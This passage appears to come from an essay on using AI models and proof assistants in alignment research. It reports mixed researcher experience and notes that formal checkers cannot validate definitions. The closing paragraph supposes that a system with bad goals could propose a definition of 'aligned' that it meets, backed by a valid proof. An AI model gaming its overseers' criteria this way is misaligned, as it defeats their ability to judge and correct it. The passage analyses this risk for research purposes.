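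However, proofs that are easy to produce can help people reject bad definitions. A researcher who proposes a definition of a goal could use a prover to check whether every possible policy meets it, and might learn within minutes that the definition is empty. The researcher could then try many more definitions than before. Someone would still have to decide which of the remaining definitions captures what people care about, but researchers would waste fewer years between attempts.

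Reports from people in the field this year are mixed. In the discussion *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a collaborator of David Lorell's says that Lorell tries to hand work to language models on average at least once a day when they are working. The collaborator found the models good at finding known facts and sometimes able to combine a few of them into a technical proof, and said they had greatly sped up coding. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. Asked about Fable and Sol, the collaborator said both were definitely better at what earlier models could already do, but that it was too soon to judge them on new theory. More capable models have come out since.

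*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a MATS project about people whose present and future selves work against each other, already acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with its mathematics. In the discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), one participant doubts that more mathematical talent will help much, because it isn't feasible to direct people to the parts of alignment that matter. If so, it will be at least as hard to direct an AI system to them.

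Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this difficulty in 2014. They wrote that people who understand ideal Bayesian reasoning could ask a capable system to find better approximations to it. Before probability theory, it would have been far harder to ask for good ways to revise one's confidence, because nobody could have said exactly what the request meant. Lean makes it safe to accept a proof from an untrusted system, but no such checker exists for definitions. A system with bad goals could therefore propose a definition of "aligned" that it satisfies, along with a valid proof that it does.
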